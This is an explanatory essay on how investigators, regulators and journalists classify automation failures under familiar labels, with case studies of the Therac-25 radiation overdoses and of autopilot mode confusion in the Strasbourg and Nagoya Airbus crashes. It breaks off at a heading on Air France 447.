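# How automation and AI failures are classified as familiar accidents, and what developers learn from them

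## Who classifies accidents, and how a label steers learning

When a machine that does part of a person's job fails, accident investigators, regulators, police officers, insurers and journalists classify the failure, sometimes within days. They mostly choose from categories older than the machine, such as driver error, pilot error, a faulty switch or a defective part. The choice matters because each category has a customary remedy. Pilot error leads to more training and a defective part leads to a replacement, and either remedy may leave the design of the automation unchanged. Aviation and nuclear power had this problem decades before anyone raised it about artificial intelligence (AI).

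The crash of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 shows how one accident can fit two categories. The plane approached too low and too slowly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the crew had mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control, monitored the airspeed poorly and waited too long to abandon the landing (reproduced in Gawron 2019, *Automation in Aviation*). It also cited the complexity of the autothrottle, which sets engine power, and the flight director system as a contributing factor. Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately. The complexity and poor description made a "mode error" more likely, in which a pilot acts as if the system were in a different setting. An airline that classifies the crash as pilot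 error would retrain its pilots, but if the crash is an automation problem, Boeing also needs to make changes. The NTSB recorded both problems but put the crew's errors first, and it faulted Boeing for how it described the system.

Absorption means filing a failure under an existing category whose usual remedy leaves the automation unchanged. The opposite mistake, false novelty, means treating a failure as unprecedented when known lessons already cover it. Either way, people miss the systemic lesson, a finding about design, testing, organisation or oversight that applies beyond the single event. A familiar label can also be right, for example when a driver did fall asleep.

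A systemic lesson is useful only if someone records it, explains it and addresses it to the developer, and the developer acts on it. The developer here is the organisation that designs and builds the system, not the airline, hospital or driver that operates it. Completing one step does not guarantee the next. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) examines how considerations other than an accident's causes influence which remedies investigators recommend.

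### Who does the filing

The NTSB investigates transport accidents, determines their probable causes, issues safety recommendations and evaluates how well other government agencies protect safety, according to its summary of its mandate under the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. It cannot order a manufacturer to change a product. In an NTSB report, "probable cause" is the formal statement of what caused the accident, which the Board keeps separate from contributing factors and legal blame. The NTSB states in its publications that federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Stilgoe notes in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* that the Board examines every air accident in the United States but only some highway crashes.

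Regulators ask the narrower question of whether a product is defective or breaks a rule. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does this for cars, and its defect investigations normally end with a decision on whether a recall is necessary. A recall is a manufacturer's formal remedy for a safety defect, and may now be only a software update. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs and can order changes to them later. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices and collects reports of malfunctions and injuries from the companies that sell them and the hospitals that use them.

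The label for a car accident depends heavily on who was supposed to be driving. Engineers use a scale from SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, called driver assistance, the car steers and brakes while a human must supervise. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated system does all the driving, at least within set limits. The same collision therefore tends to be attributed at first to the driver in a Level 2 car and to the company in a Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi.

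Police officers look for an offence, while insurers want to know which policy covers the loss and whether they can recover the money from somebody else. Journalists need an explanation quickly and often take it from the organisations involved. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) traces the coverage of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Reporters relied on press releases from the plant's management, the state governor's office and the nuclear regulator. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error on its front page. When the official report came out two months later, the Associated Press again led with human error and mentioned only at the end of its story that control rooms are often badly laid out.

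### What changes with the label

An accident's label affects which data people collect. After a Tesla with its driver-assistance software engaged drove under a truck near Williston, Florida, in 2016, the police faulted the truck driver for failing to yield, while NHTSA's defect investigators demanded Tesla's complaint records, test logs and engineering specifications. Data on near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are harder to collect because there is no wreck to examine. Aviation partly addresses this with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports without fear of punishment. But people report only what they notice. An FAA team that reviewed such reports together with accident files in 1996 found lack of mode awareness in 6% of them, and suspected that the figure was low because, as Gawron quotes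 the team, "it is difficult to report what one is not aware of".

Labels also determine which events are counted together. The FAA team attributed 28% of its reports to "incorrect settings", which covered poor interface design, poor understanding of the system and simple slips. Each of these causes needs a different remedy, and the total doesn't help in choosing among them. A separate FAA report counted accidents by the cause codes in its database without checking whether the codes were accurate. One code, "Improper Operation of Brake/Flight Control on Ground", could cover both an accident in which a badly designed control misled the pilot and one in which the pilot braked clumsily. An analyst looking for design problems would not find the first.

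The label can also affect who receives an investigator's recommendations. Jerome Lederer, a leading figure in aviation safety, objected in 1974 that "pilot error" did not explain why an accident had happened. He wanted categories that recorded how people and machines interact, such as "pilot error induced by design of aircraft" (quoted in Elish). That category gives an investigator a reason to write to the manufacturer, while an investigator who can choose only "pilot error" is more likely to write to the airline's training department.

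The law keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits, but the assumptions behind them can still enter. A federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and US courts have consistently treated the pilot as ultimately liable, even when software does most of the flying. Elish also suggests that people who believe an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights.

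### Why the nearest human is an easy answer

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of why such accidents happen in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will eventually fail seriously because they are so complex and so tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can intervene. Three Mile Island was his model case. On this view, anyone who blames the last person who touched the controls misunderstands the accident. But Perrow did not conclude that learning is hopeless. He regarded air travel as unusually well placed to pursue safety, and Stilgoe credits this to the industry's habit of learning from its accidents.

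Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may take the moral and legal blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The presidential commission on the accident recommended more attention to human factors engineering, the design of equipment around what people can perceive and do, but it also wrote that without the human failures the accident would have been a minor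 incident.

Certification rules can make the pilot a crumple zone, the part of the system that absorbs the blame, before any accident happens. Under the FAA's standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Elish argues that the crash of Air France 447 into the Atlantic in 2009 arose from the interaction between pilot and autopilot. No category of machine failure covers such an accident, so only the pilot can be said to have failed. She expects operators to be blamed this way mostly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents, before slower inquiries have reached the manufacturer. Her evidence is a few well-known cases and mainly American coverage of them, so it shows how this happens but not how often.

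In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight assumed a linear model, in which causes lead to one another in chains, however elaborate. The researchers argue that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions of their model, and that those causes then typically become the specific problems people try to fix. Investigators whose manual has no place for confusion between operator and software will seldom report it. The study covered only manuals, though, and experienced investigators may well look further than their manuals require.

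Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of technology, is more concerned with who does the learning. He defines social learning as how society and its institutions make sense of novelty, and he fears that a "privatization of learning" will replace it. Tesla collects data from its whole fleet, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that when one car learns something they all do. Regulators, rival manufacturers and the public do not share in this learning. When the magazine *Consumer Reports* called for a moratorium on Tesla's Autopilot, the company answered that it made its decisions on "real-world data, not speculation by media", and those data were its own. Such a company can correct a fault for all its customers without giving outsiders an explanation they could use. In terms of the four stages, the developer acts, but hardly anyone outside can check what it learned.

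Stilgoe also warns against treating each AI failure as something new, drawing on Steve Rayner, who argued in 2004 that presuming novelty prevents learning. Innovators who are sure that this time is different see no reason to study what went wrong before. Rayner also described a "novelty trap", in which a company promotes its product as transformative while assuring regulators that it is only a small step beyond existing ones. Stilgoe observes that self-driving car engineers are now relearning the "handoff problem", which is that a person who has only been monitoring an automated system is slow to take control of it. In driving simulators, people have needed as long as 40 seconds to regain full control. Ergonomists knew the problem from aircraft autopilots. In 1980, the researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry asked, in a list that Gawron reprints, whether there is a "warm-up delay" when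 an operator goes from monitoring to controlling.

### How often investigators blame human error

If absorption were the rule in official investigations, "human error" should dominate their findings. People often attribute 75% to 80% of accidents to it. C. W. Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, and C. M. Holloway of NASA tested this claim on 26 major US aviation reports and 27 from Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB), published from 1996 to 2003. They extracted every cause and contributing factor, and each man independently sorted these into his own categories. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents* summarises the results. Their later paper, *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, extended the work to 114 NTSB reports on all kinds of transport. The table gives shares of all causes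 and contributing factors, with a range where the two analysts differed.

| Reports | Individual error | Organisations | Equipment and design | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation, 1996–2003 (26) | 37% | 48% | 12% | 3% |
| Canadian aviation, 1996–2002 (27) | 50% | 22% | 20% | 8% |
| US highway, 1996–2004 (21) | 31–36% | 42–44% | 18–20% | 2–4% |
| US, all transport, 1996–2004 (114) | 31–32% | 49–50% | 16–17% | 2–3% |

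The NTSB generally looks beyond the operator for causes. Neither analyst found individual causes without organisational ones in any of the 21 highway reports, though nine of the 30 aviation reports cited individuals and no organisation. The Canadian figures for human error are higher, and they rise further when only probable causes are counted, to 56% for one analyst and 75% for the other. Johnson and Holloway attribute much of the difference between the countries to the many private pilots of small aircraft in the Canadian sample, where there is less of an organisation to find fault with. Even for Canada, they consider it "inaccurate to assert" that the operator always gets the blame or that investigators usually ignore organisational causes. They also report preliminary signs that human error, after falling between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, rose again in NTSB reports from 2004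 to 2006.

These results weigh against the strongest versions of the complaint, but they do not settle whether lessons reach developers. In this coding, "organisations" means the companies involved and the regulators. Design is the category closest to the developer's work, and investigators mostly listed it as a contributing factor rather than a probable cause. In the highway reports, the analysts counted one and four design items respectively among the probable causes, against 11 and 15 among the contributing factors. The San Francisco finding followed the same pattern.

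The coders ran into Hollnagel's problem too. The TSB does not separate causes from contributing factors, so each analyst had to, and Johnson and Holloway admit in *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports* that they were "predisposed to view human error as a more salient probable cause" than management or regulation. The recoding studies also sampled only cases that an agency thought serious enough for a full investigation. The TSB received reports of 1,812 accidents and 1,374 incidents in 2002 alone, while the seven-year sample contains 27 investigation reports. The studies therefore give no evidence either way about crashes recorded only on a police form or as a database code.

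## Therac-25: radiation overdoses blamed on a switch

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six cancer patients massive overdoses. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account and draws on FDA memos, letters and sworn testimony in lawsuits. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book on software safety, that nobody officially investigated the accidents, although the FDA did examine the machine's defects.

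The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger, because the filter that evens out the X-rays also absorbs much of the radiation. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. A third turntable position held a mirror and a lamp for aiming, and the beam was supposed to stay off there. If the strong beam came on without the X-ray equipment in its path, the patient received far more radiation than the doctor had prescribed.

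The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits that blocked the beam when something was out of place. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, which one programmer had written over several years, reusing code from older machines. The company's safety analysis of March 1983 did not cover programming errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

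### What the hospitals and AECL first thought

On 3 June 1985 a 61-year-old woman at the Kennestone centre in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. Her oncologist at first attributed her reddened skin to her disease or a normal reaction, and her doctors kept sending her back to the machine. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could fire electrons without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers told him three days later that it could not. He later estimated that the woman had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal single dose is about 200. She lost a breast and the use of an arm. AECL did not investigate even after she sued that autumn.

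At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The machine stopped so often that operators routinely pressed "P" to proceed, and this operator did so until it locked after the fifth pause. The patient came back with burning pain and swelling. The clinic suspected an overdose, and AECL sent an engineer. AECL concluded that a microswitch, one of three that signal the turntable's position to the computer, had probably failed briefly.

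In December a woman at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state developed red stripes on her hip. The staff considered her chemotherapy, then the trays that shape the beam, then the heating pad she slept with, but an X-ray showed that the pad's wires did not match the stripes. AECL wrote to the hospital that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital settled on "cause unknown".

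On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up, corrected the mistake and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and its display indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed "P" to proceed. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she did not know that the patient was already getting up to fetch help. He described an electric shock, and the doctor who examined him suspected nothing worse. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault, and suggested an electrical problem. An independent engineering firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. The patient died five months after the accident.

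Four days after the machine returned to service, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. The patient died three weeks later. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, stopped using the machine at once. He and the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, repeated the sequence until the message reappeared. They found that the fault appeared only when somebody edited the entry quickly, as an experienced operator does. Hager had to practise before he could produce it at will. An AECL engineer telephoned the next day to say that he could not reproduce it. After Hager explained how fast to type, AECL produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

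### The two software faults

The Tyler fault was a race condition, an error in which the outcome depends on the timing of parts of a program running at the same time. One part of the program read the operator's entry and set the strength of the beam. Another part read the same entry and positioned the turntable. Setting the magnets that steer the beam took about eight seconds, and the program should have checked for corrections throughout, but a coding mistake made it stop checking after the first of several short delays. If the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, the screen showed electrons and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The program appears not to have compared the beam settings with the turntable position. The beam was too intense for the instruments that measured the dose,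 and they gave a low reading, so the operator saw an underdose.

The sixth overdose, again at Yakima, had a different cause. On 17 January 1987 an operator used the aiming position to check a patient's alignment and then gave the "set" command to return the turntable to its treatment position. The beam came on with the mirror still in its path. The patient should have received 86 rads but may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April. AECL checked the hardware for a week before examining the software.

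While the machine prepared for a treatment, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. Any nonzero value made the program check the turntable. The counter occupied one byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator had given the "set" command during one of those passes. AECL corrected this by having the program store a fixed number instead of counting.

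The burn had the same stripes as the earlier patient's. The hospital looked at her case again, found a chronic ulcer and dead tissue under the skin, and concluded that the Therac-25 had overdosed her too.

### Why the microswitch closed the inquiry too soon

AECL's engineers simulated the microswitch failure they suspected and found that a single broken connection could give the computer an ambiguous turntable position. They redesigned the signal so that the computer could still read the position if any one switch failed. But they never reproduced the Hamilton malfunction, and AECL admitted to the FDA that it could "only suspect" the cause. It still told hospitals that the change had made the system safer by "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000).

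The Yakima physicist wrote that the staff had not believed the machine malfunctioned in December 1985 because AECL had fitted new safety devices that September and claimed they were such an improvement. Leveson and Turner think AECL's figure for the improvement may have come from combining the failure rate of a microswitch with those of the other interlocks, which would not account for software errors. The FDA also accepted the switch diagnosis. It classed the resulting recall as Class II, for defects unlikely to do serious harm, and audited the modifications, after which hospitals returned to normal use.

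Software errors in a system like the Therac-25 are easy to mistake for hardware faults because the program reads sensors and sends commands to motors, so almost any error can look like a sensor or motor that failed briefly and then recovered. Only a log of the program's internal state could distinguish the two, and the Therac-25 kept none. In January 1987 Ed Miller of the FDA noted that the counter fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose as well. Leveson and Turner also consider software the likelier cause of that overdose, though they say nobody can now determine which errors, if any, caused the first three accidents. The microswitch may have failed, but AECL was wrong to stop investigating when it only suspected this.

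In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic's operator recommended a device separate from the computer to verify the turntable's position. The Canadian radiation regulator asked for the same in November, as did the clinic's lawyer the following January. AECL did not install one. It would have guarded against a misplaced turntable whether a switch or the program was at fault, and the second Yakima patient needed that protection. It might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the operator wanted but the beam was wrong. The regulator also wanted certain dose errors to force a full reset instead of letting the operator continue with the "P" key. AECL reduced the permitted retries from five to three.

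### Blown fuses in Chicago

The Tyler software error was also present in an older machine, the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's radiation therapy centre, heard about Tyler and wondered whether the centre's Therac-20 had the same problem. He could not reproduce it at first. Then he noticed that, ever since the centre acquired the machine, it had blown fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week, and then worked normally for months. New students make many mistakes and correct them in unusual ways, and Borger found that the fuses blew when certain editing sequences were used. The same software error was responsible. He told the FDA, which notified the other Therac-20 users.

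Leveson and Turner call the error "just a nuisance" on the Therac-20, because its protective circuits did not depend on the computer and kept the beam from turning on. Each of those shutdowns was a near miss, but nobody treated it as one. The label "blown fuse" was correct, but the usual remedy is a new fuse, which leaves the program unchanged. No injury drew attention to this absorption, and it is harder to notice than a wrong diagnosis because the label is true.

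The Therac-20's interlocks also made its software look safer than it was, because the machine's injury record gave no reason to distrust the code. AECL reused routines from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25, and its quality assurance manager apparently did not know this until after the accidents. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety depends on the whole system in which software runs, so code that is harmless in one machine can be lethal in another. They also advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control.

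### What changed afterwards

After Hager identified the editing fault, "software bug" replaced "faulty switch" as the explanation, and it too could have ended the inquiry. AECL first responded with a letter on 15 April 1986 telling hospitals to remove the cap of the "up" key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and declared the machine defective on 2 May. On 10 February 1987, after the second Yakima overdose, the agency demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable and asked AECL to advise hospitals against routine use, advice that stood until August. On 18 February, an FDA director wrote in an internal memo that the software might well contain other dangerous errors, even if AECL's latest correction worked. The final plan contained more than 20 changes, including a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive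 pulse, independently of the software.

The four stages came out of order here, because the lesson reached AECL before anyone could explain the overdoses. AECL heard from Still about the danger of an unspread beam within weeks of the first overdose, and from the Canadian regulator about an independent check before the third. Hager supplied the first solid explanation in April 1986. AECL acted fully only in 1987, under pressure from the FDA and from a group of hospital users who met and compared notes. Leveson and Turner credit the users with finding the problems and forcing the company to respond.

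The recall list in *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, gives the cause of the Therac-25 recall as "two software defects" and does not mention the missing interlocks. The list also shows no device report from the manufacturer, AECL, although Leveson and Turner date the company's accident report to April 1986.

Hospitals were not required to report device problems at the time. The FDA had required manufacturers to report them since December 1984, but it learned of the Kennestone overdose only after the Tyler accidents. Underreporting was common. In a GAO study of ten hospitals published in 1986, staff reported only 51% of 1,176 device problems to anyone outside the hospital, and fewer than half of those that injured a patient. The FDA knew of less than 1%. Manufacturers did little better. Only a quarter of those expected to report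 did so in any given year, according to *Medical Devices*, testimony to Congress by the head of the GAO (Bowsher, 1989).

Congress responded with the *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990*, which gave hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities ten working days to notify the FDA and the manufacturer of a death that a device had probably helped to cause, and to notify the manufacturer of a serious injury. The Act generally keeps these reports out of private lawsuits, much as the law does with NTSB reports. The duty took effect in November 1991, and the later wording in the U.S. Code (2010) covers any device that "has or may have" contributed to a death. Reporting still depends on someone suspecting the device. In The Cancer Letter's *Marcia Crosse* (2017), a GAO director described how the FDA went many years without receiving any report about power morcellators, surgical tools that could worsen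 an undetected uterine cancer.

Software practice changed more slowly. The FDA had insisted that AECL test the program thoroughly after every modification, and after the accidents it added software to its guidelines. In *The Therac-25*, a review written three decades later, Leveson (2017) called the FDA's first response impressive but its later follow-through weak, with more emphasis on reporting accidents than on preventing them. She found that engineers in many industries still replace hardware protection with software, trust reused code because it has run for years, and blame operators for confusing designs. She also warned against drawing the wrong technical lesson from the case, since nearly all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors like the Therac-25's.

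Leveson's sharpest criticism is of risk figures like AECL's. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about in 30 years, she wrote, a probability calculation had persuaded managers that the accident could not happen. Nobody can tell from accident files how often such calculations were right, because a correct one is seldom followed by an accident. As an alternative, she offers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bars predicted probabilities and accepts only verifiable evidence. The Navy had lost no submarine in the programme in 54 years, after losing one every three years on average before it began.

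## Cockpit automation: how aviation came to record mode confusion

An airliner's autopilot can mislead its pilots even when every part works as designed, whereas a programming error misled the Therac-25's operators. An autopilot has many modes, which determine what it controls and what target it aims for, and turning the same knob can have different effects in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when the crew believe the automation is doing one thing while it does another. During the 1990s, especially after two Airbus crashes, investigators and regulators increasingly recorded mode confusion as a distinct problem.

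### The same digits in two modes

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain near Strasbourg in darkness and cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The plane was descending at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast as the approach required. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the captain had said in his briefing that the descent slope was 3.3 degrees.

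The pilot could give the A320's autopilot a slope in degrees, in flight path angle mode, or a rate in feet per minute, in vertical speed mode. Both modes used the same knob and the same small window on the control panel, and a separate button switched between them. The window left off the last two digits of a vertical speed. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an online account of the crash and its lessons, gives the two readings as "-3.3" for the slope and "-33" for the rate.

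The rate of descent is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the slope. At about 170 knots, or 17,200 feet per minute, the intended 3.3-degree slope would have required a descent of roughly 1,000 feet per minute. (The Commission used a figure of about 800, which corresponds to a slower approach.) The plane instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute, a slope of nearly 11 degrees. It crashed about 45 seconds after the descent began, about 2,400 feet lower.

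The flight recorders did not store the autopilot's mode, so the Commission had to infer it. At the start of a steep descent, the A320's autopilot pitches the nose down in the same way whatever the target, then begins to ease off as the plane approaches the target. In this flight's configuration, it would have begun easing off when the descent rate was 1,050 feet per minute short of a vertical speed target. The recorded data contain a small jolt from this easing at about 2,250 feet per minute, which fits a target of 3,300. In angle mode, even the steepest setting, 9.9 degrees, would have produced the jolt at about 1,965. The Commission concluded that the plane was almost certainly in vertical speed mode.

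The Commission could not establish what the pilots believed. One explanation, which it called "quite probable", was that they thought the plane was in angle mode, because they had forgotten to press the button or had pressed an identical one nearby that converted altitude to metres. Another, which it found just as plausible, was that they meant to use vertical speed mode and dialled in 33 because that was the number from the briefing. The first is mode confusion, while the second is closer to a slip of memory. A fault in the control panel was also possible but "not very probable". Investigators knew of one panel that had passed wrong values to the autopilot in about 1.4 million flight hours.

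Whichever explanation is right, neither pilot noticed the descent in time. The Commission faulted them for this. They had skipped the standard spoken checks and were absorbed in lining up with the runway. The captain extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact because the plane was gaining speed, apparently without asking why. But he had only 162 hours on the A320, and the co-pilot had 61. The panel showed the digits three times as large as the letters identifying the mode. Airbus taught pilots to confirm each command on the main flight display, but that display did not show the target for the descent.

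Certification had not exposed the problem. Before the A320 entered service, observers logged 97 crew errors on 50 real flights and 20 simulator flights, and found no misunderstanding of the autopilot's modes that they could attribute to the cockpit's design. The Commission pointed out that the evaluators were mostly test pilots and officials, who knew the aircraft better than airline pilots would and flew it for different purposes. It also noted that pilots make new kinds of errors while learning a novel cockpit.

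### An older label that also fitted

The Strasbourg crash was also a standard case of controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew fly an airworthy plane into the ground while still in control of it. According to an American study cited by the Commission, such accidents caused 2,705 of the 5,675 deaths in air transport between 1979 and 1989. The usual remedy is a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when a plane gets dangerously close to the ground. The United States began to require these systems in 1975. American accidents of this type had averaged 2.8 a year over the previous five years, and there were none in most years after 1978.

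Air Inter's planes had no ground proximity warning system. The airline had tested early versions in 1976 and 1977 and rejected them because of false alarms, which its fast descents and approaches made more likely. France had also exempted itself from the international standard. By 1992, about 95% of the world's aircraft covered by that standard carried the equipment. The investigators concluded that it would most likely have prevented the crash, and European rules later made it compulsory.

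The familiar label, controlled flight into terrain, was correct here, and its remedy, the alarm, was good, but that remedy left the autopilot unchanged. The alarm guards against a badly chosen mode and many other mistakes, and the Commission knew of crews who had discovered a mode mix-up only when the alarm sounded or they saw the ground. Filing the crash only under that label would still have been absorption, because the next crew would have faced the same ambiguous window. The FAA now lists the crash under both "Controlled Flight Into Terrain" and "Automation".

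### Incidents that never reached Airbus

Other crews had made the same mistake. Gawron lists an A320 at Gatwick in July 1988 whose crew intended to descend on a three-degree slope but were in vertical speed mode, and almost landed three miles short of the runway. In June 1990 a pilot approaching San Diego set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees and caught the error only after the plane had descended well below its proper path. The Commission of Investigation found at least two very similar incidents, in different countries, that neither the manufacturer nor the certifying authorities nor other operators had known about. These may or may not include the Gatwick and San Diego incidents.

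Some organisations did know of the danger. One operator had forbidden its crews to use angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training. Another airline systematically analysed its flight recordings in enough detail to study such events, but kept the results to itself to avoid upsetting a delicate agreement with its staff. French regulations listed the duty to report incidents among disciplinary provisions and did not promise confidentiality. The Commission thought this would probably deter pilots from admitting errors that nobody else had noticed. The system had completed the first of the four stages, recording, and in scattered places the second, explanation.

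By 20 February 1992, one month after the crash, the French civil aviation authority had moved to warn airlines about confusing the two modes, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993). The Commission had also made a preliminary recommendation about the design. In the final version, published in *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the Commission asked for an unambiguous readout on the control panel and for the target value to appear on the main flight display. It also asked certifying authorities to take likely human error into account, and called for a study of how manufacturers could better predict what users would do with a new cockpit.

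Airbus changed the panel so that it now shows a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300". The FAA also describes a main flight display that shows the chosen rate or angle. But no regulator responded to the accident with an airworthiness directive, an order that makes a modification compulsory.

### Nagoya and the 1996 review

The crash of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994 killed 264 people. In Gawron's summary, the crew accidentally operated the go-around switches while flying the approach by hand. These switches put the automatic systems into the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. Excess engine power took the plane above its landing path, and the crew pushed the nose down to get back. They then engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode and adjusted the tail to raise the nose while the pilots pushed it down. When the crew finally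 tried to climb away, the badly trimmed plane pitched up and stalled, meaning its wings lost lift.

Nagoya, like Strasbourg, had a precursor. In February 1991, an Airbus A310 of the German airline Interflug was making an automatic go-around at Moscow when the pilot pushed the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up. The plane went through several extreme swings before the crew regained control.

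After Nagoya the FAA set up a team with members from NASA and the European aviation authorities. The team's report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), covers modern airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. The team looked at errors and incidents as well as accidents, and decided to "look beyond the label of flightcrew error" to the design, training and regulation behind it. It heard concerns about mode awareness for every aircraft type it studied. Pilots often described being surprised by the automation and asking, "What is it doing now?" The team acknowledged that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the generation before them, but argued that the remaining accidents had a common pattern that fixing one cockpit at a time would not remove.

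Many of its recommendations concerned design. The team wanted the FAA to review the autopilots of all large airliners for behaviour that could put a plane in a dangerous attitude or take it subtly off course. It asked industry to lead the writing of design guidelines for future cockpits. According to the trade news outlet FlightGlobal, the team also proposed checking new cockpits for features that induce error, updating the autopilot standards and making human factors a core discipline of cockpit design. Existing certification rules had dealt with pilots mainly by limiting their workload, and the A320's test flights had also concentrated on workload. The team recommended that investigators examine design whenever human error might have played a part.

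In January 1997 a British minister told Parliament that the UK regulator was considering the team's 51 recommendations (Hansard, 1997). The team had expected resistance, and the aviation journalist David Learmount quoted its warning that economic pressures discourage safety changes that are not strongly linked to an accident. The main change to the American autopilot rule came in April 2006, ten years after the review and fourteen after Strasbourg. The amended rule requires designers to minimise crew errors and confusion about the behaviour of the flight guidance system. The FAA states that it intended the rule and its accompanying guidance to address many of the Strasbourg findings. European regulators adopted similar requirements.

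### Reporting, recorders and rules

The Commission of Investigation called aviation one of the few fields with a feedback system for learning from experience. It judged that the system worked well for technical faults but poorly for how crews used their equipment.

Confidential reporting is the best known of them. The American Aviation Safety Reporting System offers protection from punishment and collects accounts of mistakes that left no damage. One pilot quoted in the 1996 review told of a captain so busy programming the flight computer that the plane missed its assigned altitude by 1,000 feet, and added, "No one looks outside." The system also records successes. Between 1983 and April 1991 it received 64 reports from crews who had had a ground proximity alert, and in at least 35 the alert had prevented an accident. French pilots had no equivalent protection in 1992, but since 1987 French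 rules had required airlines flying large planes without a flight engineer to analyse flight data anonymously and not use it against pilots.

Flight recorders let investigators check a crew's actions against data. The A320 recorded 213 measurements when the minimum was 25, but left out many autopilot modes and the targets that pilots selected. The investigators used simulations to work around this gap. They recovered the final seconds from a fire-damaged tape by photographing its magnetic pattern through a layer of garnet. Specialists opened the recorders the day after the crash, in the presence of a judge who was conducting a separate criminal inquiry.

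International rules helped findings cross borders. Under Annex 13 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, investigators look for ways to prevent accidents and do not apportion blame. The United States had a representative at the Strasbourg inquiry because American industry had helped make the engines. Another annex requires the country where an aircraft is registered to have a system for reporting defects to the aircraft's designer. Airbus also collected incident reports through its own representatives at the airlines. The 1996 team had only four manufacturers to consult about the aircraft it studied, so it could question them all. Because these arrangements existed together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed, but before the Strasbourg accident they had not been enough to alert Airbus to two mode mix-ups.

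### Air France 447

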